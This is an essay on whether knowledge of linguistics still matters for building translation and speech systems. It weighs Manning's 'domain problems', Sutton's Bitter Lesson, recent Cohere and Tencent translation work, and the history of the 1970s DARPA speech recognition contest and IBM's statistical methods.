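# The Domain Problem: Is Knowledge of How Language Works Still Needed to Build Language Technology?

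## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Language technology is software that translates, transcribes or summarises human language, or answers questions in it. For decades, its builders wrote linguists' findings about grammar and meaning into it by hand. Most current systems instead use general learning methods and very large amounts of text, and researchers disagree about whether their builders still need to know how language works.

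The AI company Cohere recently built a translation system for fifty languages. Its team didn't need knowledge of grammar to design the model, but did need a little to fix it. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team took a general-purpose model the company already had and trained it further in five steps, largely on translations that other models had produced. Nobody wrote rules about word order or verb endings. But when people read the early output, they found that the model handled idioms and levels of politeness badly. To fix the politeness, the team collected text in eight languages with explicit formality distinctions, including Japanese, Polish and Spanish. It then had a language model label each sample as formal, informal or ambivalent, partly by its grammatical markers. Somebody had to know that these languages make this distinction and that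 readers care about it.

In 2015, when neural networks with many layers ("deep learning") were spreading quickly through the field, Christopher Manning, who teaches linguistics and computer science at Stanford, told people who work on language not to panic, because "the central issue remains the domain problems" (*Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, 2015). As an example of the work to be done, he gave a scheme for writing down grammatical structure in the same way for all languages. The linguist Norbert Hornstein made the phrase singular in a reply, the blog post *Never thought I would say this* (2015). Although he calls it a problem, Hornstein's "domain problem" is the belief that the way a field of knowledge is structured matters a lot even to someone whose aim is purely practical. The phrase is not an established term. The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposite side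 in 2019, arguing that general methods win as computation grows.

### The terms, with examples

Domain structure means the regularities that specialists in a field describe. In language, these include grammar, word formation and relations between meanings. Generic learning means training a general-purpose model on data, with little in the model's design that is specific to the field.

A language model, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, assigns a probability to every possible string of words. It usually does so one word at a time. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the probability of a sentence that starts "John eats a" begins with this product:

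P(John) × P(eats | John) × P(a | John eats)

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle term is the probability that "eats" comes next, given that the sentence began with "John". Current language models estimate these probabilities with a neural network, and their makers usually train them further to follow instructions.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on general text. The model guesses the next word, or a word that the trainer has hidden, and adjusts its numbers after each mistake, billions of times. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, explains that this simple task teaches the model so much because every kind of knowledge helps with some of the guesses. Filling the gap in "Abraham Lincoln was born in ___ in 1809" requires a fact, while "the dogs ___ loudly" requires a verb. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on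 a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. For instance, each example in Cohere's politeness data pairs an English sentence with its counterpart in a language such as Korean and includes an instruction that states how formal the Korean should be.

Language models read and write tokens, which are often pieces of words. A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function, so "walked" consists of "walk" and "-ed". Tokens follow common sequences of letters and need not match morphemes. A program might split "unhappiness" into "unh" and "appiness", where the morphemes are "un-", "happy" and "-ness". Letters alone also do not identify a morpheme. The plural of "sheep" has no ending, and Raskin (1985) points out in *Linguistics and Natural Language Processing* that the "-s" of "walks" can mark a verb in the third person while the "-s" of "books" marks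 a plural noun.

A parse is an analysis of a sentence that shows how its words group together or depend on each other. In "Thetis loves a mortal", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014), "Thetis" depends on "loves" as its subject, "mortal" depends on "loves" as its object, and "a" depends on "mortal". Parses matter to translators because the same words can have two parses. In Raskin's "old men and women", either everybody is old or only the men are, and a translator may have to choose one reading.

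Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, is a notation for showing who did what to whom in a sentence as a labelled graph. It depends less on the sentence's wording than a parse does. "The dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" have different parses but the same AMR graph. In that graph, a point for the biting has one arrow to the dog, marked as the biter, and another to the man, marked as the one bitten. In 2015, Manning named AMR as an example of the kind of design work the field needed. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2024), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, count about 450 papers that feature it.

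Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose a program has to learn English verb agreement from "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". These sentences fit both a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it and a rule that the verb agrees with its subject. Only a sentence such as "the dogs near the house bark" separates the two. A program whose design favours tree-shaped analyses could prefer the subject rule before its data included any such sentence. Every learner has some inductive bias, and the argument is over whether engineers should build in one specific to language.

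### Four places where the knowledge can sit

Knowledge of language can enter a translation system through the model's design, the training data, the definition and testing of the task, or the engineers' own expertise. A team may need it in one of these places and not in another, as Cohere's system shows.

The design of Cohere's system includes almost no knowledge of how language works. The system is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer computes a representation of each token as a weighted mixture of the representations of other tokens, and repeats this through many layers. No part of it is reserved for nouns, verbs or clauses. Opitz and colleagues looked for assumptions about grammar or meaning in the published training procedure of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and found none there either. On the 2026 test texts of WMT, the field's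 annual machine translation conference, Cohere's system scored 83.6 out of 100, and the best rivals in the comparison reached 81.6. (An OpenAI model did the scoring, and Kocmi, as the paper discloses, also helps to organise the WMT task.) These scores show that a team can design a system that translates well without a grammarian, but not whether some grammar in the design would have helped, since the open models in the comparison are also general-purpose language models.

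For the training data, however, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere prepared not only the politeness labels but also 512,000 sentences to teach the translation of idioms. They also prepared data to teach the model to respect a customer's glossary. A model could have scored well on these data by inserting every glossary entry, so the team added decoy entries, words and phrases that fitted the topic of the text but did not occur in it. A language model then removed any decoy that was merely an inflected form or a compound of a word in the text. People chose these linguistic categories, and the language model applied them to each case. Human work on individual cases did not always help. When the team trained its model to spot translation errors from human labels alone, it hardly improved on the baseline, the simpler system used for comparison. The team tentatively attributed this to disagreement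 among annotators and switched to labels from a strong model.

Knowledge of language is most plainly needed to define and test the task. The organisers of WMT (2026) planned to test whether systems can follow an instruction to write formally or informally, including the choice between formal and informal words for "you", such as "vous" and "tu" in French. They count a failure to follow the instruction as a translation error, and human judges evaluate the systems. Other researchers contribute test suites, which are sets of hard sentences that each test one phenomenon. Sponsors of the test translations and human evaluation include the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies, the Institute of the Estonian Language and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage.

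Models are taking over part of the judging, though. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) compared an automatic judge with ten annotators who had majored in English. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores to produce the reference. When choosing the better of two translations, the automatic judge agreed with the reference 59.9 per cent of the time and the average annotator 54.7 per cent, even though the reference was based on the annotators' own scores. Experts still set the standard in this study, but they were no longer needed for routine scoring.

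Knowledge in an engineer's head is the hardest kind to identify, because it may leave no trace in the finished system. It guides the choice of what to try and what to suspect when something breaks. In 1985 Raskin argued that any serious language project needed a linguist on staff, because the facts about language it required were not available in any single published source or in a usable form. The linguist also had to be "weathered", which meant knowing which of the discipline's rules not to apply. Part of that reasoning has probably lost its force, since an engineer can now ask a language model which languages mark formality. A model may be less help in diagnosing faults. The fourth of Cohere's five training steps improved some scores but made the output worse in a few low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training. The team traced the fault to the automatic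 judge, which was weak in the same languages. To catch such a fault, someone or something has to tell good output from bad in the languages concerned, and that may take a fluent speaker more than a grammarian. Opitz and colleagues make a similar point about datasets, where the knowledge required ranges from proficiency in a language to formal training in linguistics.

### Two senses of "domain"

In Manning's remark the domain is language itself, but much of the industry uses the word to mean a subject or a kind of text. The WMT organisers refer to the news, social and spoken domains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how early translation researchers tried to describe the "sublanguage" of a particular domain, such as weather reports.

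A person can easily have one of these two kinds of knowledge without the other. Tencent worked with the team behind the game *Honor of Kings* to adapt its translation models to video games. Game text is full of placeholders and formatting tags, and one broken tag can crash the game on a player's device. Somebody who has shipped a game knows this, but a professor of syntax may not. A medical example is the chest X-ray report in Manning's 2022 essay, which a radiologist and a language model each summarised. The radiologist wrote "left basilar airspace disease" and the model wrote "retrocardiac airspace disease". Both phrases are good English with the same grammatical structure, and it takes a radiologist to judge whether the difference matters to the patient.

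So evidence about one kind of domain does not carry over to the other. If extra training on medical text improves a medical system, that is some evidence of the value of medical knowledge, but very little evidence of the value of parses.

### Building systems and explaining language

Whether knowledge of language helps people build a system is an engineering question, separate from the scientific question of whether that knowledge, or the system, explains how human language works. Opitz and colleagues distinguish by purpose between natural language processing, which develops technology, and computational linguistics in the narrow sense, which uses computation to answer questions about language.

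Hornstein, who works on the scientific side, illustrates the gap between science and engineering by pointing out in the post that general relativity has yet to make much difference to land surveying and that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. He suspects that engineers would do better with a shallower description of syntax than the one theorists are after. If so, a theory of grammar could be true of people and useless to Cohere. Equally, a system that translates well with no grammar in its design does not show that people get by without one.

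Manning wanted the field to return to the science, and gave the example of Whitney Tabor, who in 1994 used a small neural network to model how "kind of" turned from part of a noun phrase ("that kind of knife") into a hedge ("we are kind of hungry"). One commenter under *Never thought I would say this* thought Manning's real message was that neural networks could help linguists, not that linguists could improve neural networks. Manning's article supports both readings, which is one reason people on different sides can cite it. For a team deciding whether to hire a linguist, only the engineering question of whether linguists can improve neural networks matters. Raskin had already warned such teams against working on a purely linguistic problem instead of something the project needs.

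### From hand-written rules to large language models

Histories of the field usually divide it into stages. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, caution that these stages overlapped, since each approach kept adherents while it was out of fashion. The rough order is still useful for seeing how the role of linguistic knowledge changed.

The translation programs of the 1950s looked up words one by one and adjusted word endings and word order with a few ad hoc rules. From about 1970, programmers built grammar into their programs. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for giving orders to a simulated robot that moved toy blocks, had a procedure for parsing a sentence that looked for a noun phrase and then a verb phrase. The parse failed if either was missing or if words were left over. Programs of this kind worked in the small worlds they were built for but were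 very hard to extend beyond them.

Statistical methods took over between the late 1980s and 1995. Researchers at IBM used parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations), which they could find in the records of bilingual parliaments, to estimate how to translate. Church and Liberman recall a joke from those years that the IBM group's speech recogniser improved every time the group fired a linguist. Early attempts to learn grammar from plain text mostly failed, so researchers turned to trained annotators, including linguistics students, who marked up thousands of sentences with parses for programs to learn from. These labels now supplied the linguistic knowledge that rules had supplied before. The layout of the systems also still reflected linguistic knowledge. They typically ran as a chain of components in which one labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed, and others worked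 on meaning.

From about 2013, neural networks represented words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. By the late 2010s, a single network that worked on raw text could beat the chain of components on the standard tests. Pretraining, from 2018, removed much of the need for labelled examples. Google Translate went through most of these changes. It used statistical methods in its early years, switched to neural networks in 2016, and in 2020 moved to one transformer for all its languages, with a token in the input to mark the language. Although nobody gives such a model a parse, Manning reports in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* that researchers who examined pretrained models of this general type found that they represent the syntactic structure of sentences, because doing so helps them guess the missing word.

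## The view that the problems of language need specialists

Models that learn syntax from plain text seem to leave linguists with little to do. Some machine learning researchers expected this before such models existed. At a 2015 workshop in Lille, one of them, Neil Lawrence, said that natural language processing was "kind of like a rabbit in the headlights of the Deep Learning machine". Manning's 2015 article, written partly in reply, contains the core of the case for specialists.

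### Manning's argument

Manning starts from two doubts that Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, had expressed the year before. Jordan admired natural language processing, and said that with a billion dollars he would set up a NASA-sized programme to work on it. But he was not convinced that deep learning would solve its problems. Deep learning's results were weaker in language than in vision. He also doubted that the way forward was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures", models whose inner workings nobody specifies.

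Manning agreed that deep learning had produced spectacular gains elsewhere, such as Google's recent 49 per cent cut in voicemail transcription errors, but nothing similar in the higher-level processing of language. Manning thought this could easily remain so, because such gains might be possible only in signal processing, where the task is to recognise words in a sound wave or objects in a photograph. But Manning was "much less convinced" by Jordan's objection to big data and black boxes, and called the basic recipe of deep learning "compelling and powerful". In that recipe, the researcher chooses an architecture and a measure of error, and the model organises itself to reduce the error.

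Manning had other reasons for staying calm. He thought a field could only benefit when the most influential people in machine learning called it the problem to work on. He also saw his field as "the domain science of language technology", so its future did not depend on which learning method was best. "The domain problems will not go away", he wrote. A new method may change how a program learns to translate, but somebody still has to work out what a good translation is, or how to describe grammar so that the same labels work for Finnish and English.

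Manning drew on a blog post by Joseph Reisinger to say who would do this work. Startups kept pitching "generic machine learning" to Reisinger, who thought the idea ridiculous. In his view, nobody could sell machine learning as a standard commodity, the way Amazon rents out computers, because it is "closer to design than coding". Manning added that the designers are the people in linguistics and natural language processing.

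"Design" here can mean choosing the structure of a model, or deciding what a system should do and how to tell whether it does. Manning seems to have meant both, since he wanted the field to spend less effort on beating records and more on "problems, approaches, and architectures".

### Haghighi's products

Three years earlier, Aria Haghighi (2012) had made a similar case in *What it takes to build great machine learning products*, drawing on experience with language software. Haghighi claims that progress comes from insight into a particular problem and rarely from better general-purpose learning.

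The main example is translation. There are far too many possible English sentences for a standard classifier to pick the one that matches a foreign sentence, so somebody has to break the problem up. The IBM researchers who founded statistical translation gave each foreign word a few possible English equivalents, each with a probability, and then reordered the chosen words into plausible English. This worked badly for a word like the German "abends", which means "in the evening", because the model would normally produce a single English word. One of IBM's models did allow several, but it gave the right combination a low probability. Phrase-based translation solved this by learning translations for strings of words. This created a new difficulty, because nothing in the training data marks "in the evening" as a unit. Still, Haghighi thought this change in how researchers divided the problem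 had improved translation far more than sophisticated learning techniques inside the pieces.

Haghighi's other examples concern what to build, which a better algorithm cannot decide. Researchers usually treated summarising several documents as choosing sentences from them and putting those in order. They can model and test that, but readers may not want a summary assembled from other people's sentences. Similarly, a program that detects opinions might report only that a restaurant review is favourable, when the user may want to know that the reviewer loved the food and hated the decor.

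The essay is a weaker argument for hiring linguists than it looks. Someone who had studied many bad translations could have spotted the trouble with "abends" without any theory of grammar. The "phrases" of phrase-based translation are strings of words that the data support, whether or not a grammarian would call them phrases. Haghighi also credits much of Google Translate's later progress to a massive engineering effort to scale the method to the web, which is closer to the opposing view.

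### What happened to the forecasts

Less than a year after Manning's article, Google reported a dramatic gain in translation, which is not a signal processing task. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the neural network that replaced the company's phrase-based translator. The team used the same implementation for every language pair, without "language-specific adjustments". Nobody had to decide how to find the phrases any more, so the new system no longer included the design that Haghighi had presented as the key insight.

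Google's headline figure was a 60 per cent reduction in errors, although nobody had counted errors to get it. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences per language pair on a scale from 0 to 6. The reduction is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For English to Spanish, with the new system at 5.428, the old one at 4.885 and the human translators at 5.504, it comes to:

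(5.428 − 4.885) ÷ (5.504 − 4.885) ≈ 0.877

English to Spanish improved the most of the six directions tested, and English to Chinese improved the least, by 58 per cent. The sentences were fairly simple and out of context, and Google was testing its own product. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) is a useful check because people did mark individual errors in that study. The neural system made 54 per cent fewer errors than a plain phrase-based system. A phrase-based system with extra linguistic information attached to its words fell between the two.

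So the dramatic gains extended beyond signal processing, though Manning had suggested they might not. Google's system still used some specialist knowledge of translation. Neural translators sometimes skipped part of a sentence, so the team added a penalty for leaving source words uncovered. This penalty and a correction for length raised the system's BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, from 30.3 to 31.4 on the sentences used for tuning. But the two corrections added little after the team had trained the model further, directly for a score of this kind, raising BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2. Wu and colleagues think the model had by then learned to attend to the whole sentence.

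Hornstein, in *Never thought I would say this*, predicted more boldly than Manning that brute force would run into its limits on language. He argued that deep learning does well when the pattern is already in the data and the task is to extract it from the noise, and that language is a different kind of problem. Unless advocates of brute force built in the "intricate structural constraints" of language, he expected them to ignore the difficulty, shrink the problem until it went away, or keep promising that a solution was five years away.

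As a forecast about engineering, this view has been wrong for languages with plenty of text. After its release, Manning told Stanford Engineering's podcast *The Future of Everything* that ChatGPT had been "a shocking surprise" even to people in the field. Until about 2017, he recalled, researchers valued language models for making output fluent, but nobody thought predicting words would be the way to achieve understanding. He said researchers had been pleased if a program generated one reasonable sentence, and now it could write a coherent five-paragraph story. One commenter under Hornstein's post had anticipated this in 2015, finding it hard to imagine that a system with specific insights from generative grammar, Hornstein's school of linguistics, would outperform a massive "dumb" network.

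Another commenter proposed the stricter test of learning the basic properties of language from 30 million unlabeled words, as a child might, instead of from 30 billion. Models trained on far more text have succeeded, but their success does not settle whether built-in structure would help a learner with only 30 million words.

The optimists were also wrong about timing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2014 that within a few years a chip in the ear would translate like the Babel fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Apple introduced translation through its earbuds in September 2025. Which? tested it with four bilingual speakers and found it generally accurate, with some grammatical inconsistencies (*We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*). At launch the feature covered five languages and needed a compatible iPhone, according to Engadget's *Apple's AirPods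 4 with ANC and AirPods Pro 2 will also support Live Translation*.

Manning's claim that the domain problems will not go away would hold even if one general method could learn every language task, because people would still have to choose the tasks and recognise a good result. Reisinger's point is weaker now, because companies sell access to general-purpose language models by the token, much as Amazon rents out computers, and a customer can build a product on one without designing any machine learning. Haghighi's question about summaries remains open. A language model can write a new summary instead of stitching sentences together, but somebody has to say what a particular reader needs from it.

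That person could be an editor or a doctor instead of a linguist. Manning himself later described knowledge of language structure as useful, which is a much weaker claim than calling it necessary. On the Stanford podcast, he compared his field to bioinformatics, where it is useful to know some biology, and said that in the same way "there's value in understanding what the structure of human languages is".

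### The case after large language models

Opitz and colleagues base most of their case on this surviving part of the argument. The acronym RELIES in their title stands for resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language.

They count the datasets that people use to train and test systems as resources. They cite work in which reference translations became better and more varied after linguists paraphrased them, and other work in which professional translators ranked translation systems correctly but casual online workers did not. For evaluation, they cite a WMT study in which most automatic measures failed to penalise translations properly for reversing a negation. A tester has to think of negation before writing such a test. Tencent's automatic judge is not an isolated case. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*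 (2026) reports that on some tasks models agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. But test designers still have work to do. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their findings from that year's WMT contest "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

Linguistic knowledge might make up for missing data in low-resource settings. For instance, some languages of Canada express so much in a single word that a speech recogniser built around whole words keeps encountering words that were not in its training data.

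Interpretability and explanation concern what researchers can say about a model once it exists. To describe what it has learned, they need terms from linguistics, such as "clause" and "negation". One group studied individual units in a network using pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, one correct and the other not. Opitz and colleagues argue that even when a method for inspecting networks doesn't use linguistics, researchers need linguistic analysis to check that its explanations make sense.

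The study of language differs from the other headings, as they acknowledge, because it covers people who use language technology for research, such as a historian of English who searches old texts with a parser. Such research gives linguists a reason to want good tools and can suggest new tasks to engineers, but it does little to show that a company building a translator needs a linguist.

The article's concessions are as important as its headings. It accepts that if the field had developed with only a cursory understanding of language, many of its systems "might look similar", although the field itself would look very different. It also says that explicit linguistic knowledge is not necessary for high accuracy on all tasks, and reports mixed results from attempts to combine neural networks with explicit linguistic structures. These concessions give up most of the claim that engineers need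 such knowledge to design a model. The remaining argument concerns the data, the tests and the engineers' own understanding.

The case is reasonable, but two features of the article make it look stronger than it is. Opitz and colleagues define linguistics broadly enough to include translation, language teaching and rhetoric. On that definition, the professional translators who ranked systems correctly are evidence for linguistics, but a team could take the same evidence as a reason to hire translators and no syntacticians. Opitz and colleagues also collect examples in which linguistic knowledge helped, and acknowledge that these are illustrative. They don't compare teams that had this knowledge with similar teams that lacked it, so they can't show how much a team would lose by going without it.

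### Whether language shaped the transformer

Another argument is that the model's design does contain knowledge of language, in a form so general that people overlook it. Henderson (2020), in *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning*, argues that neural networks succeeded in language by adopting some essential features of grammars rather than replacing grammars outright.

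Grammars of all the main schools describe a sentence as a set of parts that have properties and stand in relations to each other. A fixed set of rules allows for any number of parts. Many early neural networks instead represented everything as a single vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Suppose such a list has entries for red, blue, square and triangle. A red square next to a blue triangle switches on all four entries, and so does a red triangle next to a blue square, so the network cannot tell the two scenes apart. This is called the variable binding problem, and it also arises in language. A reader of "the old dog chased the young cat" has to connect "old" with the dog.

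In Henderson's view, attention solves this problem but recurrent networks do not. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and update a single vector as they go. Attention is the weighted mixing that a transformer repeats in every layer. Researchers introduced it for translation, as a learned version of the word alignments that older systems had computed separately to record which source word matched which translated word. A network with attention keeps a separate vector for every word and applies the same learned operations to each vector, so what it learns about a word in one position carries over to words in other positions.

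A transformer receives even the order of the words only as a property of each token, like any other feature. Henderson therefore calls it an "induced-structure model", one that can represent parts and learn the relations between them without being given a tree.

Henderson's best evidence comes from experiments in which networks learned to turn a sentence into its parse. Trained on the standard hand-parsed collection, a recurrent network scored below 70 out of 100 without attention and 88.3 with it. Henderson's 2004 parser, which had the structure of parsing built into its network, scored 90.1. Attention thus recovered most of the benefit of the hand-designed structure. But in the same set of results, a network without attention scored 90.5 after training on a very large collection of automatically parsed sentences. Henderson takes the results to show that structured representations capture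 real generalisations about language. They also suggest that enough data can replace structure in the model, although existing parsers had put the structure into this data.

Critics can reply that engineers now use the same design for images, robotics and biological data, so it is hard to describe as knowledge of language. Henderson's own illustration supports them, since it is about coloured shapes and the problem came from neuroscience. Any learner that deals with several objects at once has to keep track of which properties belong to which object. More recent evidence also supports the critics. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), transformers learned to track which variable held which value in a computer program, although their design contained no symbolic operations. They used the numbers passed from layer to layer as a kind of addressable memory.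 The design made binding possible, but the model had to learn it in training, and it learned from programs instead of human language.

Henderson can still claim that attention came out of work on translation by people who knew that words had to be aligned. Linguists had also insisted for decades that a single vector was not enough, and they were right. But he shows only that the transformer fits what grammars require, not that linguistics guided its inventors, who also valued how efficiently it ran on parallel hardware. His critics can claim that whatever language contributed is now part of a general tool, which an engineer can use without knowing its origin. Henderson notes that designers in 2020 still fixed by hand the units into which they divided a text and the levels, such as words and syntax, at which a model represented it. He expected that networks could learn the units, but suspected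 that the levels might be innate in people and impossible to learn from data.

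## The view that general methods win as computation grows

Henderson suspected that people would have to supply some of a model's structure. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers who act on such suspicions lose in the end. Sutton is known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but his two-page essay is about artificial intelligence in general. People have been replying to it since it appeared.

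### Sutton's argument

Sutton makes four observations from 70 years of research. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves.

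Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation. He thinks most researchers choose their methods as if the computing power available to them would never grow. If that were so, building in knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially. If it halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. The extra computation can improve a program that learns, but not a list of grammar rules.

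This explains why general methods catch up, but not why built-in knowledge should do any harm. Sutton accepts that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other" but says that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method, which makes it harder to run on a much larger scale. A big enough team could find time for both approaches, but whether it can avoid the added complexity depends on what kind of knowledge it builds in.

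The examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.

Sutton then goes beyond the history and concludes that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, not their own discoveries. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that this is a plan for recreating a problem-solver, which is a different aim from solving a given problem. A company that sells translations has no reason to care whether its program discovered Finnish grammar or got it from a book, so only the historical argument matters to it.

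### The speech recognition contest of the 1970s

Speech recognition is the example that bears most directly on whether engineers need linguists. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned history, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories predicted in 1969 that recognisers would remain very limited unless they understood speech about as well as a native speaker. In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a five-year project to build systems that could understand speech about one narrow subject. The systems had to handle connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences.

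The teams built a great deal of linguistic knowledge into their systems, as *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes in detail. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words, phrases and meaning. Each module posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could use them. In one example, a user asked a document-retrieval program, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Once the system had recognised "are", its grammar allowed 292 possible next words, and a check against the sound eliminated 277 of them. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, used a grammar that included knowledge of travel planning.

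Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, held most of its knowledge in a single network of 15,000 nodes. A program built the network from the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Every path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. When somebody spoke, Harpy followed many paths at once and dropped those that matched the sound much worse than the best path so far.

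Erman and colleagues report the 1976 results, including those of a system from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The "branching factor" is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher number generally means a harder task.

| System | Test sentences | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
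| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only the Harpy and Hearsay-II results are directly comparable, because the other two systems had different and harder tasks.

The results don't fit Sutton's account of this contest, in which newer statistical methods, which did much more computation, beat special methods full of human knowledge. The winner, Harpy, was full of linguistic knowledge and did about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II. Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's accuracy to its efficiency, which let it keep more possibilities open, its better rules for the joins between words, and the extra tuning its builders had done. Sutton could count the efficiency as a success for search, but the rules are a success for knowledge of speech. Reddy, who had worked on both Carnegie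 Mellon systems and so was not neutral, described the project in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* as one of the few cases in artificial intelligence where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

### Hidden Markov models

The statistical method Sutton means is the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as produced by a series of states that nobody can observe directly. For a single word, these states correspond roughly to its sounds in order. At each moment the model either stays in its current state or moves to another, and it emits a fragment of sound. When a speaker drawls the word "table", for instance, the model stays longer in the state for the vowel. Each move and each emission has a probability, and the recogniser uses these to work out which series of states most probably produced the sounds it receives. Nobody has to estimate the probabilities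 by hand, because an algorithm goes over recorded speech repeatedly and adjusts them to make the recordings more probable.

One such model, Dragon, came out of the DARPA project. James Baker demonstrated it at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Over a range of tasks, it got 51 per cent of sentences wrong, against 69 per cent for the university's earlier knowledge-based system, Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower. This fits Sutton's account well, since the more statistical system did more computation and made fewer errors. But to build Harpy, Bruce Lowerre then took Dragon's network and removed the probabilities of moving between states, according to the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Harpy still learned some of its pronunciations and sound templates from data.

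IBM pursued the statistical approach outside the project. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how the group that Frederick Jelinek led there treated recognition as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy channel. Given a sound A, the recogniser looks for the string of words W with the highest value of:

P(A | W) × P(W)

Hidden Markov models supplied the first term, the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The second term is the probability that anyone would say those words. Suppose the sound in a recording has a probability of 0.005 if the speaker said "till Bob" and 0.004 if the speaker said "tell Bob", but "tell Bob" is ten times as common. The difference in the second term outweighs the difference in the first, so the recogniser correctly chooses "tell Bob".

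For the second term, IBM used trigrams, which predict each word from the two words before it. The basic estimate is a matter of counting:

P(barks | the dog) ≈ count of "the dog barks" ÷ count of "the dog"

If "the dog barks" never occurs in the training text, this estimate is zero and the recogniser will get the phrase wrong. The group therefore mixed in estimates from pairs of words and single words. A trigram contains no grammar and could not connect a verb with a subject five words earlier. Nevertheless, by 1984 IBM had a recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that worked in roughly real time if the speaker paused between words.

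According to KubeDojo, statistical systems began to show decisive advantages in the later 1980s, in the shared tests DARPA had set up by then. One of these systems was Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which combined hidden Markov models with the network search used in Harpy. So Sutton is right about speech recognition in the long run, although he is wrong about who won the contest.

The full history fits the four observations better than Sutton's own version does. Built-in knowledge won first and then became an obstacle. Harpy could recognise only sentences that its grammar permitted, and Reddy acknowledged that the design did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words or to more complex syntax. Erman and colleagues noted a possible solution, since falling memory and processing costs would make larger networks feasible. This is Sutton's premise, but they used it in favour of a system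 with built-in knowledge. Cheaper computers would still not have removed the need for somebody to write a grammar for everything people might say.

### Jelinek's remark about linguists

The joke that IBM's recogniser improved whenever a linguist left goes back to Jelinek. KubeDojo dates it to a workshop talk in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988, and quotes it as "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." Rogers (2026) uses a version about speech, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Jelinek remembered a milder wording, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up", and the remark is not in the published proceedings. The exact wording therefore can't be settled from the record, which matters a little because the version Jelinek remembered has linguists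 leaving rather than being fired.

The milder version also fits what Jelinek wrote about the group in 2009. IBM's management had decided that a speech group would need linguists and lent it three. When the group needed a model of English, Stan Petrick, one of the linguists, offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did, so the group turned to trigrams. The three linguists later went back to their department.

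Jelinek's group was still sure that a grammatical approach would beat trigrams, and in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of parsed sentences from the University of Lancaster. The group wanted quantity more than quality, and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguistic experts as annotators. It also tried to improve its predictions by using the parts of speech of the preceding words, but this did not help. That failure is a small exception to Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

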